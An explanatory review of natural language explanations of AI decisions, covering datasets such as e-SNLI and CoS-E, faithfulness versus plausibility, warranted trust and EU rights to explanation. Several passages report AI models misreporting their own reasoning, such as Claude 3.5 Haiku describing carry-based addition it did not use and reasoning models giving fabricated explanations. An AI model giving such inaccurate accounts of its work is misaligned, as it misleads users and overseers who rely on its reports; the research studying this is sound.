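# Natural Language Explanations of AI Decisions: What They Add to Trustworthiness and How They Mislead

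## What is a natural language explanation, and why might it make AI more trustworthy?

A natural language explanation is one or more ordinary sentences giving the reason an AI model chose an answer. For example, a model might read a premise ("An adult dressed in black holds a stick") and a hypothesis ("An adult is walking away, empty-handed") and have to decide how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The right answer is "contradiction". A person who knew the answer wrote this explanation of why it is right: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

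That sentence is one of roughly 570,000 that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected from online workers for *e-SNLI*. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). These three answers are the labels the model must choose from. A reader learns very little from a label alone, because a model that answers "contradiction" may have connected the stick with the hands, or may have learned that hypotheses containing a certain word usually contradict their premises. An explanation states a connection that a reader can accept or dispute. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) still trained and tested models on the dataset in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

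### Why sentences, when one could mark words?

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and sorted them by form. A highlight consists only of words marked in the input, such as "extraordinarily horrendous" in a film review labelled "negative". A free-text explanation, the kind e-SNLI contains, consists of sentences with no restriction on their wording. Structured explanations fall between the two because they use ordinary language but have to follow rules. In WorldTree, a set of school science questions, each explanation is a chain of short facts, about six on average.

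Highlights work when the evidence is explicit in the text, as in the film review, but they work badly for relations between words. Suppose the premise is that a woman is on a mountain, the hypothesis is that a person is outdoors, and the explanation highlights "woman", "person", "mountain" and "outdoors". Entailment runs in one direction, which the highlights don't show. As Camburu and colleagues point out, a reader cannot tell whether the model learned that a woman is a person, which is true and what the entailment needs, or that a person is a woman, which is false. Nor can the reader tell whether the model paired "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors" in the first place.

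Sometimes the reason for a label is not in the input. In one e-SNLI example, the premise has a white race dog running on a track, and the hypothesis has it running around his yard. The label is contradiction, and the person explaining it wrote that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Nobody can highlight that fact in the input because neither sentence contains it. An absence is just as hard to highlight. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a dataset about personal attacks, where the label "no attack" is justified because the comment contains nothing offensive. They also note that people writing free text leave things vague and explain the same kind of case inconsistently, and that quality is hard to control.

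### Who wrote it, and when

People call texts with very different origins "explanations", and evidence about one kind may not apply to another. A human-written explanation, like the one about the stick, is a person's account of why an answer is right. It is about the two sentences, not a model. Researchers use such explanations to train models and to judge what models write. A self-explanation is a text that a model writes about its own decision. It is post-hoc if the model writes it after the answer is fixed. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer while working the problem out.

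An explanation can influence a model's answer only if the model generates it before the answer. Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the answer. A model that explains itself post-hoc produces $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$ and then an explanation $e$ with probability $p(e \mid x, y)$, so $e$ cannot have helped produce $y$. A model that reasons first produces a trace $t$ with probability $p(t \mid x)$ and then the answer with probability $p(y \mid x, t)$. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on AI in mobile networks, uses this second formula to argue that a trace can help cause the answer, whereas a justification fitted to a fixed answer need not reflect whatever produced it. But the formula does not show that the trace does cause the answer, because the answer also depends on $x$, and a model could arrive at the same $y$ whatever $t$ is.

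So of a post-hoc explanation one asks whether it reflects what drove the decision, and of a trace one can also ask whether the answer depended on it. Cheah and colleagues keep these two questions apart, and a good result on one is no guarantee of the other. (Some older work uses the terms differently. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, reserves "post-hoc" for separate tools that explain a finished model from outside.)

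### Convincing and accurate

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's decision. Imagine a bank whose model rejects everyone whose postcode ends in 7 because of a quirk in its training data. If the model writes "The applicant's income is too low for a loan of this size", the explanation is plausible and may even be true of the applicant, but it is unfaithful. "The postcode ends in 7" would be faithful but unconvincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a text generator trained on human-written explanations favours plausible ones. It learns to write what people would write, with no guarantee that the result reflects what produced the decision.

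*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, while it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined calculation with something like a lookup table, with entries such as "add something near 36 to something near 60". When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and didn't mention the lookup table. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before they answer also gave fabricated explanations, and did not acknowledge the influence of their own reasoning traces.

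Many researchers nevertheless treat traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. It judged that 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, based their method or a safety claim on the assumption that the trace accurately describes the model's computation. How serious this is depends on how often traces mislead, which researchers dispute. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that one common test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful, even though any short text has to leave out most of what a network computes.

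### Trust and trustworthiness

An explanation may make people trust a model more without making the model more trustworthy. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines both trust and trustworthiness relative to a contract, meaning a particular behaviour the user counts on, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it can do so and accept some risk based on that belief.

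In the e-SNLI example of the adult with a stick, a reader risks nothing by relying on the model's answer and can quickly work out the right one unaided. For this reason, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues consider natural language inference poorly suited to studying trust. Researchers can use e-SNLI to test whether a model writes good explanations, but it is a poor way to study how those explanations affect people who depend on the model.

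The most useful idea in their account is warranted trust, which is trust caused by the model's trustworthiness. To test for it, researchers could measure how much people trust the model, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But a user who trusts a model because of its interface would still trust it if someone secretly broke the model, so that trust is unwarranted even when the model is good.

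A fluent explanation could easily have the same effect as the interface. The bank's model might write its sentence about income just as smoothly if its decisions were random. On this account, an explanation produces warranted trust only if the user understands the model's real reasoning and that reasoning matches what the user already considers good reasoning for the task. The second condition matters because a layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree on a specialist question without knowing whether the branches make sense. People can also come to trust a model through its record, without any explanation, much as they trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses.

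An explanation can therefore also succeed by lowering trust. If a model cannot do what users are relying on it to do, they should distrust it, and an explanation that leads them to do so is a good one. A study that only counts how many people say they trust the model more after reading an explanation would record this as a failure.

### What explanations are supposed to achieve

The case for explanations is really several claims, which can be tested separately, and they do not all need the explanation to be faithful.

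The most ambitious claim is that explanations show whether a model is right for the right reasons. Camburu describes an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk of dying, in which neural networks outperformed older methods by a wide margin. In the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often because doctors, knowing they were at higher risk, had treated them faster. A model that relied on this pattern would rate some of the patients who most needed care as low-risk, and its accuracy on the existing records would not reveal the problem.

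Models can also take shortcuts in natural language inference. A model that sees only the hypothesis cannot be doing the task, yet it gets the label right 67% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. Camburu and colleagues tested whether explanations are as easy to guess as labels. Their hypothesis-only model got 66 of 100 test labels right, but a hypothesis-only model trained to write explanations scored under 7 out of 100. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a small 2018 network, and today's models are far better at producing a good-sounding reason for almost anything.

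More recent work on reasoning traces is cautious about how much they reveal. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that misleading traces on naturally worded questions do occur but are rare, and concluded that traces are better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) complicates this. If correct answers often come with invalid traces, even a fault in the trace is not straightforward evidence of how the model reasoned. An explanation must be faithful to show how the model reasoned. Researchers can test this by changing the input in a controlled way and checking whether the explanation names the factor that changed the decision.

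A second hope is that explanations can help models learn. People learn from explanations as well as from examples, and Camburu and colleagues wanted models to do the same. A label chosen from three options carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, while a sentence can also indicate which words mattered and how they connect. Researchers can test whether explanations help by training the same model with and without them and comparing accuracy, preferably also on data unlike the training data. This benefit doesn't depend on faithfulness, because people write the explanations about the task, and a model could learn from them yet still be very bad at explaining its own decisions.

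A person working alongside the model also needs to know when to overrule it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes the aim as trust calibrated to what the system can do. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time on a two-way choice. An explanation reveals that it does well on some kinds of case and badly on others, so the user now knows when to rely on it, even though its accuracy has not changed. The test is whether people who see explanations accept more of the model's right answers and reject more of its wrong ones than people who don't.

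Even clear success on that test would not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better by trusting the nicer-looking marks, even though the marks would be worthless as an account of the decision. Such a system might satisfy a user who only wants to catch errors, but it would mislead an engineer trying to repair the model.

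Finally, explanations might let people contest decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The court held that the customer must be able to understand and challenge such a decision. It also held that whoever is responsible for the data must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Such an explanation uses a counterfactual, which is a changed version of the input used to ask what the decision would then have been.

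The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If an applicant is told that their income was too low when the decision was really based on their postcode, they will send in payslips, but the decision will still depend on the postcode. Testing this claim would have to involve measuring whether people who receive explanations get more wrong decisions overturned, which is harder than measuring whether they found the explanation satisfying.

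*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system. Its original starting date was 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for classifying many such systems, including those used in employment and education, to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It is unclear how much people can use the right before then.

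## What makes an explanation good?

An explanation that helps a customer contest a refusal may be useless to the engineer repairing the model. Researchers have proposed many criteria for a good explanation, and some conflict.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) complained that most people who build explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew four main findings.

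### How people explain things to each other

Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) by features such as the number of legs, eyes and wings. Suppose it labels a picture "spider" and a user asks why.

A user who asks why a picture was labelled "spider" probably expected some other label, and a good answer depends on which one. Miller calls the expected alternative the foil. If the foil is "beetle", the answer is that this animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The number of legs would not explain why another picture was labelled "fly" rather than "beetle", since both have six, but the number of eyes would, because in Miller's simplified table flies have five and beetles have two. Contrastive questions ("why this rather than that?") are often easier to answer than plain "why?" questions, because the explainer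 only has to find a difference between two cases. But people often just ask "why?" and leave the explainer to guess the foil. Some philosophers also doubt that there always is one. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think someone who is merely curious may want the whole chain of causes.

People are selective when they explain things. Asked how spiders differ from beetles, most people would mention the legs but not the eyes or wings. When they explain an event, they select one or two causes and favour abnormal ones. To explain why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they cite faulty seals, not the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals only a likely one, but oxygen is normal because it is present at every launch.

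People also prefer causes to probabilities. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class got about 50%. But for a model that learned from data, a statistic can be part of the causal explanation. When a user asks Miller's imaginary program how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers roughly that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were spiders. This answer seems acceptable because that pattern caused the program to connect eight legs with spiders.

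Finally, people explain things as part of a conversation, so they try to leave out what the listener already knows. An entomologist doesn't need to hear that spiders have eight legs, but might want to see which eight legs the program counted, to check that it didn't mistake a twig for a leg. Slugoski and colleagues tested this by giving participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight. Some participants believed their listener already knew about George, and others believed the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to cite a cause they thought the listener didn't know.

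All of this describes what people offer and accept as explanations, but people accept some bad ones. In an experiment Miller describes, Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from a single disease or from several at once. Participants tended to prefer the single-disease explanation even when they had figures showing that the combination was more likely, although the figures weakened this preference. A model that learned to give people the explanations they like would learn this bias too.

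Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if the aim is to make people trust a system or act in some positive way. Miller's later work with Jacovi on warranted trust gives a good reason to reject this, because trust that comes from persuasion would survive if the model got worse. Miller's review also describes justifications, which give reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. The human-written sentences in e-SNLI are justifications in this sense.

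### Three ways to test an explanation

Intuition also shaped how researchers evaluated explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim objected in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that much of it came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how informative they are.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing a real task. If the explanations are for doctors, doctors use them to make diagnoses, and the researcher checks whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations from other humans help with the same task.

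Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that laypeople can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, which mostly measures plausibility. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and identify a change to the input that would produce a different output.

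Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as its length, without involving people. A computer can do this quickly for many explanations, but finding out whether shorter explanations help doctors requires testing them with doctors. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think such measures work best after experiments with people have validated them.

Researchers have mostly used the less demanding kinds of evaluation. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced methods for explaining models. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing. Another 22% included a study with users, but fewer than a quarter of those studies (about 5% of all the papers) involved experts in the field. The papers predate today's language models.

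Nauta and colleagues also collected twelve properties that a good explanation should have. The table applies them to a bank's explanation of a refused loan.

| Property | What it requires | Example for a refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the model | It cites income only if income affected the refusal |
| Completeness | It covers what drove the decision | It cites the postcode too, if that counted |
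| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | A second run on the same application gives the same reason |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | One extra euro of income doesn't produce a new reason |
| Contrastivity | It answers "why not?" or "what if?" | The applicant learns why the bank didn't approve the loan |
| Covariate complexity | It uses concepts that people understand | "Income", not "feature 212" |
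| Compactness | It is short | One sentence, not forty pages |
| Composition | Its format and wording are clear | The main reason comes first |
| Confidence | It indicates how certain things are | It gives the model's estimated risk of default |
| Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise | It avoids banking jargon |
| Coherence | It fits what people already believe | Low income is a familiar reason for refusal |
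| Controllability | The user can question or correct it | The applicant can ask about a smaller loan |

Correctness corresponds to faithfulness, and coherence to plausibility. Papers in the review that measured only one property often measured coherence. For explanations in sentences, researchers commonly counted how many words and phrases a generated explanation shared with a human-written one. A high score means the model wrote roughly what a person would write, which is no evidence that the explanation is correct.

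Nauta and colleagues illustrate the difference between coherence and correctness with an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation that points to the snow scores badly on coherence, because the snow is not part of the animal. But the explanation is correct, and the developer of this bad classifier needs to know it.

### Why people cannot judge faithfulness by reading

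Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers must evaluate plausibility and faithfulness separately. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would have a false belief about the grounds for the prediction and no reason to doubt it.

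They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations, because raters cannot tell how the model reached its decision. If they could, they would not need an explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to compare with the model's. Tests should not depend on the correct labels for the task either, because a faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. A faithful explanation of a mistake will often look wrong, and a human rater would mark it down.

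Evaluating explanations requires a substitute for human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on three assumptions, which they did not endorse.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. For models $f$ and $g$ with reasoning processes $R_f$ and $R_g$,

$$f(x) = g(x) \text{ for every input } x \iff R_f = R_g.$$

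If two models reason the same way whenever they make the same decisions, and only then, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they always agree. An explanation is also unfaithful if someone who followed it would reach a different decision from the model's, so some researchers test faithfulness with forward simulation. But it is doubtful that models that make the same decisions must reason the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a partial lookup table to add 36 and 59, while a child carries the one, and both answer 95.

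The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a single model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Suppose a bank's model refuses two nearly identical applications, and the explanations cite income in one case and the postcode in the other. Under this assumption, the method that produced those explanations is unfaithful. One such pair is enough to expose an unfaithful method, but confirming that a method is faithful would mean checking an enormous number of inputs.

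According to the linearity assumption, some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. If so, deleting the words that an explanation marks as important should change the decision, and deleting the unimportant ones should not. But in a film review containing "not bad", the effect of each word depends on the other. The assumption also fits highlighted words better than written explanations, which can cite facts that are not in the input.

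Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that none of the three holds for today's language models. A model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training.

Even with better assumptions, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method would pass as strictly faithful. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will diverge on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will eventually find one, so calling a method "unfaithful" is not very informative. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. One could ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, since it might work for film reviews but fail for question answering. One could also ask this about a particular group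 of inputs, or even a single decision.

They left open how to measure these degrees, and an average score can hide serious failures. A method might explain 99% of a bank's refusals accurately but fail on the 1% that depend on the applicant's postcode. Its average score would be excellent, yet it would mislead the people with the best grounds for complaint. Scoring groups of inputs separately would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to check the refusals that depend on postcode.

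### Short answers and complete ones

Two of the properties in the table, completeness and compactness, conflict. A list of every parameter and operation in a neural network would be a complete account of its decision, but no one could use it. A short answer of the kind Miller describes is usable because it omits most of the causes.

Adding information to an explanation can do harm even when the information is true. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from how many hours he studied each week (3 or 31). When participants also read irrelevant facts about him, their predictions became less extreme, as if the hours mattered less. The effect disappeared in a later study when participants knew the facts had been picked at random. People apparently assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant, so irrelevant details in an explanation make them give less weight to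 the relevant ones.

But people do not always prefer brief explanations. In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, which Miller also describes, listeners received explanations of why a system had recommended certain songs. The explanations varied in how correct they were and how many of the causes they covered. Correct and complete explanations gave listeners the best understanding of the system but took more effort to follow. Listeners liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. Complete but partly incorrect explanations reduced trust, but listeners still learned more from them than from correct but incomplete ones. These listeners were trying to work out how a whole system behaved, and someone with one question about one decision might be content with a less complete explanation.

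Asking why a model made one decision instead of another helps to separate harmless omissions from misleading ones. Suppose a bank's model uses income, age, debts and postcode, and an applicant asks why it refused the loan instead of approving it. If a different postcode would have led to approval and a higher income would not, then "your postcode" answers the question, despite leaving out the other factors. "Your income" is a bad answer, even though the model uses income.

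The case is harder when either change would have been enough. The bank can then choose which to mention, and it would presumably rather mention the income. Either answer is correct, but an applicant told only about the income will not find out about the postcode. Nauta and colleagues cite Gilpin and colleagues, who consider it unethical to optimise an explanation to hide undesirable attributes, and Herman, who suggests making explanations correct and complete before adapting them to the reader. An auditor could then compare the short version with the full one.

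### Who is asking?

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the explanation people need depends on whether they want to understand the model in general or one decision, how much time they have, and how much they know about the task. These factors help in comparing three kinds of reader.

Developers usually want to know about patterns across many decisions and can spend hours studying them. They might dismiss one explanation that mentions snow, but five hundred of them show that the classifier is broken. Developers can handle technical detail, and they have the least use for plausibility because a reassuring explanation may hide the fault they are looking for.

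A doctor at the bedside has only minutes and wants to know about one patient. The natural contrast for an explanation is the diagnosis the doctor would otherwise have made. Expertise also changes what seems plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may impress a layperson, while a doctor recognises the flawed reasoning behind it. Laypeople's ratings of medical explanations are therefore a poor guide to what doctors would accept.

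A rejected loan applicant also cares about one decision, but usually cannot check the model and knows little about how banks assess risk. They want to know whether the decision was fair and what would change it. Nauta and colleagues describe a measure called pragmatism, which rates how difficult it would be to make each change that an explanation recommends. Raising one's income by 5,000 is easier than raising it by 50,000, and becoming younger is impossible.

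Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", which suggests a selection rather than a complete account. In its 2025 judgment on credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that companies that want to keep their methods secret must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which decides how much the affected person may see. The amendments that postponed the classification rules seem not to have postponed the right in Article 86. *Article 113* of the amended Act does not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the amendments leave other starting dates unchanged.

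### Should people be able to act on it?

In an opinion paper without experiments, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest that a language model could translate the output of a more faithful but technical method into sentences that laypeople understand. It could also give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let the doctor choose. For a group making a decision, several models could argue different sides.

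The proposed evaluation of the medical use would compare decisions made with and without the explanations on accuracy, time and workload. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim called application-grounded evaluation in 2017. A newer suggestion is that a self-explanation could be valuable as an argument even if it is a doubtful account of the model's reasoning.

Herrewijnen and colleagues describe self-explanations as "questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable", but they also maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, which is not entirely consistent. Whether faithfulness matters seems to depend on what the reader is going to do. Suppose a model tells a doctor that a patient's potassium level counts against a certain diagnosis. The doctor can look up the level and knows what it implies, so it makes little difference whether potassium influenced the model. But the real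 cause of a decision matters to an applicant who wants to change it and to a developer who wants to repair the model.

A doctor who checks only the evidence the model mentions can still be misled, because each piece could be true while the model leaves out evidence against its conclusion. Asking for evidence on both sides reduces this risk if the model supplies the strong objections as well as the weak ones.

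People might rate an explanation as actionable even if following it would not change the model's decision. For example, "Raise your income by 5,000" is clear advice that many loan applicants could follow. To test this advice, a researcher would have to add 5,000 to the income on the application, change nothing else, and see whether the model approves the loan.

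## How are human explanations collected, and how good are they?

Researchers who want models that can generate explanations for their decisions usually start with explanations that people wrote. Most of the writers are crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. They typically receive a question with its correct answer and explain why the answer is right.

### Making e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI by hiring Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to explain the labels on sentence pairs from an existing dataset, SNLI. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label. They first highlighted the words they considered essential for that label, then wrote an explanation using those words. The explanation had to include at least half of the highlighted words with their exact spelling, since requiring all of them might have produced ungrammatical sentences. It also had to include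 words the worker hadn't highlighted, because it needed to state a link between the key words.

The rules differed by label:

| Label | What workers had to highlight | What they had to explain | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that is not in the premise | 19.55% |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence | At least one reason | 9.38% |
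| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only | At least one reason | 7.26% |

The rule for neutral pairs exists because a neutral hypothesis adds something the premise leaves open. If the premise describes a woman standing behind a child on a swing, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter, annotators should highlight "mother" and "daughter".

Workers also had to write explanations that made sense on their own. "Anyone can knit, not just women" was acceptable, but "It cannot be inferred they are women" was not. Wiegreffe and Marasović caution that this requirement was a choice made for one dataset, and that an explanation can be valid without meeting it.

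The website rejected explanations that had fewer than three words or copied either sentence. Workers could still paste both sentences into a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits every neutral pair without explaining why it is neutral. Camburu and colleagues therefore listed 56 such templates and searched the dataset for explanations that were fewer than ten single-character edits away from one of them. These made up 11% of the explanations, and the researchers replaced them with new ones.

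The finished dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair set aside for validation or testing. Camburu and colleagues report that 6,325 workers took part and wrote 860 explanations each on average. The two figures cannot both be right, because multiplying them gives over five million explanations, about nine times as many as the dataset contains. With 6,325 workers, the average would be closer to 100.

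To measure quality, the researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand. An explanation that gave two of three required reasons scored two thirds, and one that merely followed a template scored zero. The overall error rate was 9.62%. (Equal numbers of each label would give about 12%, so either the sample contained few entailment pairs or one of the figures is off.)

Entailment was the hardest label to explain. Workers had an incentive to write little, so they often gave one reason where the rules required several. A single reason was enough for the other two labels, so part of the gap between entailment and those labels comes from the grading. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis is also almost a shortened copy of the premise, which leaves little to say except to repeat the premise.

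The three human explanations for each test pair differ widely. When Camburu and colleagues compared the third with the first two using BLEU, a word-overlap score from 0 to 100, it scored only 22.51. An early model's explanations scored 22.40, although only about a third of those it wrote for correctly labelled pairs were right, so BLEU is useless for judging explanations. Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, notes that researchers instead compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand, which is slow and hard to replicate. Abzianidze proposes replacing free text with structured explanations derived from formal proofs, which a computer can score reliably.

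### CoS-E and its successor

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected explanations with fewer controls. Their dataset, CoS-E, covers multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." One worker explained each question, again highlighting words before writing. The website only checked that the worker had highlighted something, written at least four words and not simply copied the question or an answer.

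In the larger version of CoS-E, which has 10,962 questions, 529 of the explanations are "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys". Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that a single worker wrote them all. Another 522 explanations are variants of "this word is the most relevant", and 134 are "health complications". Together these make up more than a tenth of the dataset. Rajani and colleagues acknowledged that many explanations were noisy but considered them good enough to train a model.

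The rest are not much better. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by whether they added background knowledge and whether they gave away the answer, which is called leakage. Of the 1,221, 88.45% added no background knowledge. About half of those leaked the answer and did nothing else, such as "discount shop retail shop" for a question about where to find a cheap book. Under 5% of all the explanations added knowledge without leaking the answer. One of these explained why a basketball with a hole would not be full of air: "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it."

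ECQA, which Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2021, has new explanations for the same questions as CoS-E, covering why the right answer is right and why each of the others is wrong. Sun and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the explanations for 120 questions, and the workers found background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30% of the CoS-E ones.

But ECQA explanations reveal the answer more often than CoS-E explanations do. Raters who saw the answer options and the explanation, but not the question, could pick the right answer 78% of the time with ECQA and 43% with CoS-E. This doesn't matter to a human reader, since explanations naturally name the answer, but a model trained with the explanations as input may learn to copy the answer from them. Every ECQA explanation Sun and colleagues looked at also begins with the correct option, so a model could do well by choosing whichever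 option the explanation mentions first. Shuffling the explanation's sentences removes that cue.

### Reusing explanations for photographs

Writing explanations is expensive, so researchers have reused existing ones. SNLI's premises were originally photo captions, and other researchers had already replaced the captions with the photos to create SNLI-VE, a task in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) added the explanations from e-SNLI.

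A label based on a caption can be wrong for the photo, which contains more information. *e-ViL* (2021), which presents a revised version of the dataset, gives an example in which the caption describes a man and woman getting married and the hypothesis is that they are inside a church. The caption doesn't say whether they are, so the label was neutral. But another caption of the same photo describes an open-air wedding, so the label for the photo should be contradiction. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong.

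The explanations got worse too. One said "Cooking in his apartment is cooking", which makes some sense if the premise is a caption that mentions the man's apartment, but an explanation written for a photo would simply point out that he is visibly cooking. Even counting only pairs with correct labels, Do and colleagues judged just 57% of a sample of explanations relevant to the image. In the later check, 36% were incorrect, and another 22% were correct but had an obviously better alternative.

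Workers wrote new labels and explanations for the neutral validation and test pairs. For the roughly 400,000 training pairs, the *e-ViL* researchers relied on automatic filters. Each photo has five captions, and the label filter dropped a neutral pair if a language model that read all five was confident the label was wrong. Another filter deleted explanations containing words such as "synonym" or "rephrasing", which refer to the caption's wording. The label filter reduced the error rate among neutral pairs from 39% to 24% in the hand-checked sample, but only to 30% when the researchers measured errors against the workers' new labels.

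Raters thought that 82.8% of the explanations in the final dataset justified the answer at least weakly, compared with 91.4% for VQA-X and 87.9% for VCR, where people wrote the explanations for the images from the start. Some of the remaining problems come from the task itself. When three of the researchers independently labelled 100 pairs, all three agreed on only 54. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) still used the dataset, but mostly for its labels and only occasionally for its explanations.

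### Common faults and remedies

The 65 datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed cover subjects from film reviews and school science to self-driving cars and arcade games. People wrote or marked the explanations in over 90% of them, and all but one of the datasets are in English. The review found several recurring faults.

Wiegreffe and Marasović think researchers have been too quick to discard explanations that follow a template. Camburu and colleagues, who created e-SNLI, found 28 common patterns in it even after the clean-up, such as "X is another form of Y". Unlike "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", this pattern gives a reason once someone fills it in. Camburu and colleagues called such patterns a natural consequence of the task. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend first studying how people explain a task and, if their explanations share a structure, building that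 structure into the instructions.

Some datasets also have too few writers. A model can then learn the habits of individual writers, which inflates its test scores if the same people wrote the test examples. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise checking that no one has written too large a share of the dataset.

A less obvious fault is that workers often have to explain a label someone else chose. If they doubt it, their explanation is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". Ideally, workers would choose the labels they explain, or at least say whether they agree with the ones they are given. VCR, a dataset of questions about film stills, comes close because each worker wrote the question, the answer and the reason. The workers first had to pass an exam, and the lead researcher reviewed their work every 48 hours and sent feedback. Their explanations average 16 words, and almost every one is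 unique.

Wiegreffe and Marasović mainly propose collecting explanations in two stages, in which workers or a program write drafts and other workers edit them. The supporting evidence comes from a related problem, writing hypotheses for natural language inference. When people edited hypotheses instead of writing them from scratch, part of the resulting data contained fewer of the telltale patterns that models exploit. Wiegreffe and Marasović expected that editing could bring e-SNLI-VE close to the quality of e-SNLI, but they didn't test this. The unedited drafts would also be useful as examples of what a model should not write.

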